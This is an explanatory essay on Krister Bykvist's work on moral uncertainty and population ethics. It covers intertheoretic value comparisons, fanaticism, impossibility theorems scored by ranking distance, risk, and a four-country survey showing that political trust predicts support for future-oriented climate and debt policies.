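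- Other theories measure differences, but in units that we cannot compare. Here they recommend rescaling each theory's numbers so that they have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are, before taking the weighted average.

Sometimes no comparison is necessary. If eating vegetables is permissible on every view you take seriously and eating meat is wrong on one of them, you can avoid the risk of acting wrongly by eating vegetables. But Bykvist points out that population ethics may change this verdict, because eating meat that does not come from factory farms supports the creation of more animals, whose lives may be just worth living. On the total view, that could make eating meat the better option.

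Bykvist discusses population ethics in "Evaluative Uncertainty and Population Ethics", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, Bykvist and colleagues 2022). Population ethics is a hard test for the method because its theories disagree about whether the number of people matters at all.

### What makes values comparable?

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show why it is hard to compare values across moral theories. Take one population of 4 people at an average wellbeing of 50, and another of 16 people at 25. The totals are 200 and 400. If we give equal credence to the total view and the average view, the second population seems better, since ½ × (400 − 200) + ½ × (25 − 50) = 87.5. But we could also write the average view's values as 50 million and 25 million without changing any ranking or ratio within the theory, and then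 the first population would come out far better. Some philosophers conclude that there are no facts about how values compare across theories. Greaves and Ord count John Broome, who has written on the ethics of climate change, among them.

In his papers on value magnitudes, Bykvist tries to say what such facts could be. The idea comes from a view about physical quantities, on which a length such as two metres exists even if nothing is that long. He argues that values are magnitudes in the same sense, and that "x is better than y" means that x's value is greater than y's.

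This helps with comparisons that do not fit the form "x is better than y". A hiker who finds a mountain higher than she expected is comparing its height with the height she thought it had, not the mountain with itself. In the same way, if animals matter more on Peter Singer's theory than on common-sense morality, the value they have on his theory is greater than the value they have on common-sense morality. Two theories can then agree on every ranking and ratio and still differ, because everything is worth twice as much on one as on the other.

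On this account the comparisons are meaningful, but we still need to know which are correct. MacAskill and colleagues think we should settle this as we settle other ethical questions, with intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. They imagine someone who used to give her family extra weight and now suspects that everyone counts equally. If she has come to think it is arbitrary who her family is, it is natural to raise strangers to the value her family had. If the simplicity of impartial utilitarianism persuaded her, it is more natural to lower her family to the value strangers had. The two resulting theories have the same structure, but more is at stake on the first.

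Bykvist accepts that the account has drawbacks. It requires us to believe in a great many abstract magnitudes, with a separate set for each basic kind of value, such as moral or aesthetic value. The separate sets cause little trouble in population ethics, where the rival theories all concern the goodness of outcomes, but they matter more for nature. Someone unsure how a wild forest compares with human welfare must first decide whether the two contribute to a single kind of value. In the essay, Bykvist says that theories as different as utilitarianism and Kantianism seem impossible to compare.

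### An illustration

Suppose a government must choose between two policies, using invented numbers. Policy P gives present people 10 units of wellbeing. Policy Q gives them no benefit, but it adds future lives worth 100 on the total view and 0 on a view that treats added lives as neutral. Both views value Policy P at 10.

If the government's credence in the total view is *c*, the expected value of P is 10 and that of Q is 100*c*. P has the higher expected value if *c* is below 0.1, and Q does if *c* is above 0.1. At a credence of 0.2, for example, Q's expected value is 20, although the government thinks it 80% likely that Q achieves nothing of value.

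These figures are correct only if a unit of wellbeing for a present person is worth the same on both views. This is a natural assumption, since the views seem to differ only in whose wellbeing counts, but a unit could instead be worth *k* times as much on the neutral view as on the total view. P would then be worth 10*k* on the neutral view, and Q would be the better choice only if *c* is greater than *k*/(9 + *k*). When *k* is 1, the threshold is 0.1, as before. When *k* is 5, it is about 0.36, and a government with a credence of 0.2 should choose P.

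We might instead rescale the views so that the difference between P and Q is equally large on both. The original differences are 90 and 10, so *k* must be 9, and the threshold becomes 0.5. The government should then follow whichever view it finds more probable, regardless of how important the total view makes the choice look.

### What happens as the numbers grow

If Q's future lives are worth 10,000 on the total view instead of 100, a credence of just over 0.001 is enough to make Q the preferred option. Greaves and Ord show more generally that, as populations grow, the total view comes to determine the verdict in several important kinds of choice, as long as our credence in it is above zero.

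The simplest case is adding one person, at a positive wellbeing level *b*, to a population of *n* people whose average *a* is higher. On the total view, this is an improvement of *b*, however large the population is. On the average view, it makes things worse by (*a* − *b*)/(*n* + 1), which shrinks towards zero as *n* increases. If *a* is 60, *b* is 10, and we have only 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, adding the person has the higher expected value once there are at least 495 people already. If a unit of value on the average view is worth a million times as much, the threshold is around 495 million people, far fewer than are alive today. Changing the exchange rate between the theories only changes how large the population must be for adding the person to have the higher expected value.

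Greaves and Ord also estimate what this means for human extinction, one of the two problems in Bykvist's 2013 chapter. They assume that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people living in each century, and that the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing. The sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million whole lives, and the expected gain on the total view is 700 million lives. If the only alternative is a view on which future people do not count, a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify the sacrifice. In their example of settling other planets, a credence of about one in 100 million is enough.

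This result needs some qualification if we also give credence to critical-level views, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some level, usually a positive one. Credences in the total view and in critical-level views combine into a single critical level. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 20 have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 4. If the added lives are below the combined level, the case against adding them gets stronger as their number grows.

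Greaves and Ord also set aside theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, though some philosophers think incomparability is the best way to understand the idea that adding lives is neutral. MacAskill and colleagues warn that giving any credence to a theory with widespread incomparability might leave almost every option without an expected value.

For many people, the most troubling consequence is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Even someone almost certain that the total view is false must prefer a large enough population with lives barely above the combined critical level to a smaller population with excellent lives. If most of her credence in this family of theories is in the total view, the lives in the larger population will be close to barely worth living.

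Greaves and Ord defend the use of expected value in their extinction case by comparing it to insurance. It is rational to insure a house even though the chance of ever making a claim is well below 1%, and they think an honest inquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view. They concede that the repugnant result is more like "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger promises you any reward you name in return for your wallet, and a large enough promise outweighs any doubt about his honesty. They take this as a reason to modify expected value for extreme cases, though they do not think it unreasonable to reject the method altogether.

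### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The mugging is an example of fanaticism, in which very small probabilities of enormous stakes dominate a decision. *Moral Uncertainty* gives a moral version, in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which he should lie, but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. An infinite loss multiplied by 0.01 is still infinite and outweighs any finite benefit, so by this calculation he must let the ten people die. If he also has some credence in a theory on which failing to save them is infinitely wrong, both options could be infinitely bad, and the calculation gives no answer.

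MacAskill and colleagues reply mainly that the same problem arises when we are uncertain about empirical facts. For example, we should give some credence to there being an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and no decision theorist has a wholly satisfactory way of handling that. They think whatever solves the empirical problem will probably solve the moral one. They add that we could treat the absolute ban on lying as only ranking our options and use the Borda Rule, or assume that the two theories agree about how bad lying is and disagree about how much saving lives matters.

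These additional replies do not help much with the total view. It assigns finite values to finite populations and measures the differences between them, so there is no obvious reason to treat it as a mere ranking. And adjusting the exchange rate fails once the population is large enough.

Bykvist does not endorse maximising expected value without restriction. The essay contains an example in which you have a minuscule credence that brushing your teeth will cause an enormous disaster. If the disaster is bad enough, expected value tells you not to brush, which Bykvist treats as a reason for doubt. (An equally small chance of something fantastically good could cancel it out.)

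He relies on a more limited argument. Expected value explains why a driver late for work should not speed around a blind corner, even if the chance that someone is crossing the road is only 20%. If that trade-off is reasonable, the same trade-off is reasonable when the uncertainty is moral. The choice between P and Q at a credence of 0.2 resembles the driver's choice, but settling other planets on a credence of one in 100 million looks more like the toothbrush case. Bykvist does not say where between these cases the method stops being reliable, and many questions about extinction and the distant future fall between them.

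Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, challenges the claim that a solution for empirical uncertainty will also work for moral uncertainty. One popular solution is to put upper and lower limits on a rational person's utilities, so that no mugger can offer enough. The moral equivalent would be to limit the value in every moral theory we take seriously. But the total view has no such limit, since each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. We could add a limited version of the theory, but the original would still dominate our decisions if we left it any credence.

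Baker also rejects using statistical rescaling to prevent fanaticism, because it makes the method insensitive to how much is at stake. The version of the P and Q example with a threshold of 0.5 shows how this can happen. Sensitivity to stakes was the method's main advantage over following the most probable theory, so losing it is a serious drawback.

Defenders could still try to limit the agent's preferences without changing the theories. Baker doubts that rationality requires such a limit, since it seems permissible to care about each additional day of happiness as much as the last. The limit would also significantly change Bykvist's account, in which a conscientious person's preferences mirror the values on each theory and so have no limit if those values have none.

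## Can population ethics guide climate policy, and would people support it?

The expected-value approach requires comparing values across moral theories, which is controversial. In *Escaping the Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Bykvist (2024) explores a way of choosing among population axiologies that needs only their rankings of outcomes. The impossibility theorems show that no axiology can meet every plausible condition, but some might come closer than others.

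### Three conditions that conflict

Bykvist works with a simple theorem that has three conditions:

- *Mere Addition.* Adding people with lives worth living, while everyone else fares the same, makes an outcome better.
- *Non-Anti-Egalitarianism.* Of two populations of the same size, one with a higher total and average wellbeing, shared equally, is better.
- *Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion.* A vast population of lives barely worth living is worse than a much smaller one of excellent lives.

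The conflict appears with three populations, here with invented numbers. The billion people in A also exist in A+.

| Population | Wellbeing | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 60 | 60 billion | 60 |
| A+ | 1 billion at 60, 99 billion at 1 | 159 billion | 1.59 |
| Z | 100 billion at 2 | 200 billion | 2 |

Mere Addition implies that A+ is better than A, and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism implies that Z is better than A+. So Z is better than A, but the third condition implies that A is better than Z.

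Someone might reject the second condition because going from A+ to Z takes a billion people's lives from excellent to barely worth living. However, a longer sequence of populations gets to Z in smaller steps, which we can defend with weaker principles. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't solve the problem either. Arrhenius has proved theorems that instead require a theory to avoid the worse conclusion that a population where everyone has an excellent life is worse than one with a mixture of terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living.

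A theorem of this kind shows that we must give up something, but not what. If a government had to choose between A and Z, the average view would favour A and the total view Z. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, quote John Broome's worry that population loss may be a major part of what makes a climate catastrophe bad. If so, we cannot work out how much to spend on preventing one until we know how to value population.

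The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks we can identify our reasons to care about future people without a population axiology, and so can avoid the theorems. Bykvist disagrees and thinks the theorems are a problem for every reasonable moral view, according to the abstract in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Research seminar with Krister Bykvist* (2023). The 2024 paper explains that everyone should care whether we leave future people with miserable lives, and that we can restate the theorems in terms of what we ought to do, without mentioning the value of outcomes.

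### Measuring how far a theory falls short

The idea of meeting a condition to a degree comes from Geoffrey Brennan, who applied it to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual preferences into a collective ranking. Someone who wants ten bananas and seven apples a week but cannot afford them would normally buy fewer of each rather than give up one fruit. Brennan proposes treating conditions similarly, by measuring how well a theory promotes the value behind each.

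Bykvist doubts that each condition has a single value behind it. Egalitarians, total utilitarians and average utilitarians all accept Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, for different reasons. He also objects that the conditions were supposed to limit how we trade values off against each other. If we judge theories by how well they trade off those same values, we still have to work out which trade-offs are acceptable.

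Bykvist therefore measures closeness with rankings alone, using a distance that John Kemeny introduced in 1959. We write each ranking as a list of ordered pairs that includes (*x*, *y*) whenever *x* is at least as good as *y*. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that are on one list but not the other.

If A is better than Z, the list contains only (A, Z). If they are equally good, it contains (A, Z) and (Z, A), so its distance from the first list is 1. If Z is better, it contains only (Z, A), and its distance from the first list is 2. A reversal therefore counts twice as much as a tie, whereas counting disagreements would treat them alike. For longer rankings we add up the distances for each pair, so the distance between a strict ranking of three populations and its exact reverse is 6.

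Each of the three conditions ranks just one pair of our populations, so Bykvist looks only at how a theory ranks that pair. A theory that satisfies a condition is therefore at distance 0 from it, however it ranks the other pairs. A theory's overall score is the sum of its three distances.

There are 13 possible rankings of A, A+ and Z, including those with ties. The table shows six of them, with ">" for "better than" and "=" for "equally good".

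| Ranking | Mere Addition | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism | Avoidance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z > A+ > A (total view) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A > Z > A+ (average view) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A+ > A > Z | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Z > A+ = A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| A = A+ = Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A > A+ > Z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The first three rankings have the best score. All seven rankings with a tie score 3, and the remaining three score 4. Bykvist concludes that we can rule out any theory on which two of the populations are equally good. One such theory says that adding happy people makes things neither better nor worse, a view that fits naturally with the procreation asymmetry. Another treats A and Z as equally good. Bykvist's own extended person-affecting principle is not ruled out, because it allows A+ to be better than A when the added lives are good for the people who live them.

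The method cannot choose among the top three rankings. Each population comes first in one, second in another and last in the third. A majority vote among the rankings reproduces the original contradiction by putting A+ above A, Z above A+ and A above Z.

### How much depends on the details?

Whether we can rule out the theories with ties depends on how we word the conditions. Mere Addition usually requires only that the larger population be *at least as good*, but Bykvist strengthens this to "better" as a simplification. For "at least as good" conditions, he suggests measuring the distance to the nearest ranking that would satisfy them. Under this rule and the usual wording, the average view's ranking alone gets the best score, 1, while the view that added happy people are neutral can score 2, the same as the total view.

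Bykvist also notes that, strictly speaking, a theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as long as Z is not *better* than A. If we weaken that condition too, five rankings share first place with a score of 1, including the one on which all three populations are equally good. He prefers the stronger wording here because people who want to avoid the conclusion usually think A is better. But the stronger version of Mere Addition assumes what defenders of neutrality deny, so they have little reason to accept a score based on it.

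The result also depends on counting a reversal as twice as bad as a tie. If a reversal counted as more than three times as bad, the ranking in which everything is equally good would come first. Bykvist leaves other distance measures for later work.

He also assumes at first that all conditions matter equally, and later suggests weighting them by our confidence in them. Weighting can break the tie, but with only three populations the winner is the ranking that reverses the condition we trust least. If that condition is avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view wins. But we have then in effect dropped a condition, which the method was supposed to help us avoid doing.

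Weighting individual violations is more promising. Preferring Z to A seems worse when Z does not even have more total wellbeing. It seems less bad when Z has far more and its people's lives are almost better than barely worth living. A strange verdict also seems less worrying when it concerns astronomically large populations rather than realistic ones. Bykvist would increase the distance for violations that are severe or involve realistic populations, but he is unsure how to weigh severity against realism, or whose judgement of severity should count.

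He would give decision-makers considerable freedom in choosing the weights. A decision-maker who is still unsure could treat one theory as closer than another only if it is closer on every set of weights she considers. But if she considers enough sets, the three leading theories may again be impossible to rank.

With many populations, the number of comparisons each condition covers also matters. Suppose we list 1,000 pairs covered by Mere Addition and 100 covered by avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion. A theory that reverses every pair of the first kind and satisfies the other conditions scores 2,000, while one that reverses only the pairs of the second kind scores 200. The difference reflects how we drew up the list. Bykvist's result for three populations therefore carries over only if each condition covers the same number of pairs, or if we use the proportion of violations instead of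 their number.

Even comparing proportions may fail if there are infinitely many populations. Bykvist assumes a finite number and does not say how to avoid this assumption. The total view reverses infinitely many pairs covered by one condition, and the average view reverses infinitely many covered by another, so both have an infinite score. We could still say that one theory is closer to a condition than another if its violations are only some of the other's. But that does not help with theories that violate different conditions. Nor is there always a single correct proportion in an infinite set. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we list them in the usual order, but only a third are if we list two odd numbers for every even one.

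Bykvist admits that the search for a good weighted measure might end in another impossibility theorem. He thinks the search would still be useful, because examining violations of particular conditions may show that one violation is acceptable, and we would then know which condition to drop.

### Feasible populations and risky policies

Governments never choose among infinitely many people, and Arrhenius and colleagues ask whether this makes the theorems less important for policy. They point out that rival axiologies may support the same policy. Suppose a programme to educate girls in developing countries improves lives now and leads to fewer births this century. If it slows climate change enough for more good lives to exist later, the total and average views can both support it. Whether they do depends on the facts. A politician who must compromise may also need to know how much worse the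 second-best policy is, and the theories can give different answers.

They also restrict the conditions to populations below some enormous size, such as 10⁸⁰, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. They prove that an axiology can satisfy the restricted conditions from one of Arrhenius's theorems and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Their example agrees with the total view up to the size limit. Beyond it, the value of adding people at a given level of wellbeing has a ceiling, so some populations of excellent lives cannot be outweighed by any number of lives barely worth living.

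This works partly because they define the Repugnant Conclusion as the claim that every population of excellent lives is worse than some population of lives barely worth living. If population size has a limit, the largest possible population of excellent lives is a counterexample, because no population of barely worthwhile lives can be larger. But they acknowledge that many people would also object to a weaker claim. If the limit is 10⁵⁸ people and an excellent life is worth 100 times as much as one barely worth living, the total view still prefers some population of barely worthwhile lives to any population of excellent lives smaller than 10⁵⁶.

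The restriction does not resolve Bykvist's simple version either. A, A+ and Z each have at most 100 billion people and would be far below the limit even with a thousand times as many, so the three conditions still conflict. The limit would have to be much lower to prevent the conflict, and it would then need a better justification than the size of the universe.

Unlike in the theorems' examples, nobody knows exactly which population a real policy will produce. In *Population ethics under risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023) consider whether this uncertainty could help resolve the conflict between the theorems' conditions, just as some games have a stable solution only if players can randomise. The usual conditions rank only outcomes that are sure to happen, so by themselves they don't conflict over risky options.

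But the conflict returns if we add a principle from decision theory, under which one option is better than another if it is at least as good however things turn out and better in at least one possible case. Imagine three policies that all lead to the same population if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they lead to A, A+ and Z respectively. The conditions rank the tails outcomes in a circle, so the principle ranks the policies in a circle too. Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that the same method extends any of the theorems to risky options.

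Risk also creates new problems for theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. An earlier version of the paper, *Population Ethics under Risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson 2019), describes one for the average view when options are ranked by expected average welfare. Suppose we can choose between a certain outcome where everyone has welfare 60 and a gamble with a 1% chance of everyone at 10,000 and a 99% chance of a vast population at 1. The gamble ranks higher because its expected average is about 101, although it will almost certainly lead to lives barely worth living. A limit on how good a life can be would avoid this problem.

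### Would people support policies for future generations?

Even a government that knew which policy was best would need public support for it. For *Governing for Future Generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, including Bykvist and Campbell, surveyed 4,723 people in four countries in 2019. They asked how often respondents thought about people not yet born, how much they cared about their quality of life, and whether they would accept a lower standard of living for their sake.

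Each respondent then rated, from 0 to 10, their support for one randomly chosen policy that would reduce either global warming or the national debt, at some cost to people alive today. Some versions mentioned higher taxes, research on new technology (for warming) or spending cuts (for debt). Other questions covered confidence that future people would benefit, trust in the national parliament or congress, and expectations about living standards.

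| | Sweden | Spain | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,084 | 1,298 | 1,176 | 1,165 |
| Care about future people (5 or more out of 10) | 74% | 83% | 54% | 95% |
| Trust parliament or congress (5 or more out of 10) | 56% | 55% | 28% | 93% |
| Expect living standards to rise | 29% | 23% | 52% | 83% |

Most respondents expressed some concern for future people, but political trust predicted their support for the policies better than this concern did. After adjusting for demographic differences, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers typically vary) in trust went with about 0.7 points more support, compared with about 0.5 for concern. Trust was the stronger predictor in all four countries and for both climate and debt policies.

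The researchers think trust works mainly by making people confident that policies will succeed. The link between trust and support fell by about 60% when they accounted for confidence, and by 70% when they also accounted for willingness to sacrifice. Concern was more strongly linked than trust to willingness to sacrifice, but less strongly linked to confidence.

They also tested whether people think about the future as economists do. Economists usually discount future benefits, partly because they expect later generations to be richer. At 1.3% a year, the rate in the British government's Stern Review of climate change, a benefit a century from now counts for a little over a quarter of the same benefit today. People who expected living standards to rise were slightly more willing to make sacrifices, whereas the economists' reasoning would have made them less willing. They also supported the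 policies slightly more, although for climate policies alone this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for confidence and willingness.

These results do not show that people never discount. Someone might think that richer generations need less help and still support a climate policy because she expects it to work. Such reasoning may not show up in a correlation across respondents. Even if nobody discounted, economists could still be right that we should.

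The evidence about trust is also mostly correlational. Trust may increase support, but people may also trust a parliament more because it pursues policies they like. A generally positive outlook or a habit of choosing high numbers on every scale could lead to both. The survey did not ask about party preference or ideology, which might matter too. Taking confidence into account does not settle which causes which, since people who already favour a policy may be more likely to believe that it will work.

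The random assignment of questions gives firmer evidence on narrower points. Support was 0.8 points lower for policies that would raise taxes. Fairbrother and colleagues also asked some respondents about the benefits of actually reducing warming or debt, and others about the benefits if the government only said it was introducing policies to reduce them. Confidence was about 0.6 points lower in the second group, except in China. This shows that many people doubt their governments' promises, but it doesn't show that greater trust would lead them to support the policies.

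The respondents came from online panels and were more educated than the general populations of their countries, especially in China, where 86% had post-secondary education. Some may also have exaggerated their concern or trust to make a good impression. The comparison between trust and concern is therefore more reliable than the national percentages, but it still depends on how accurately the questions measured each.

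Earlier research supports part of the researchers' explanation. They cite a British experiment by Fairbrother on environmental taxes as stronger evidence that trust affects support. An earlier British survey had found more support for policies that help future generations, but its questions described the benefits as certain.
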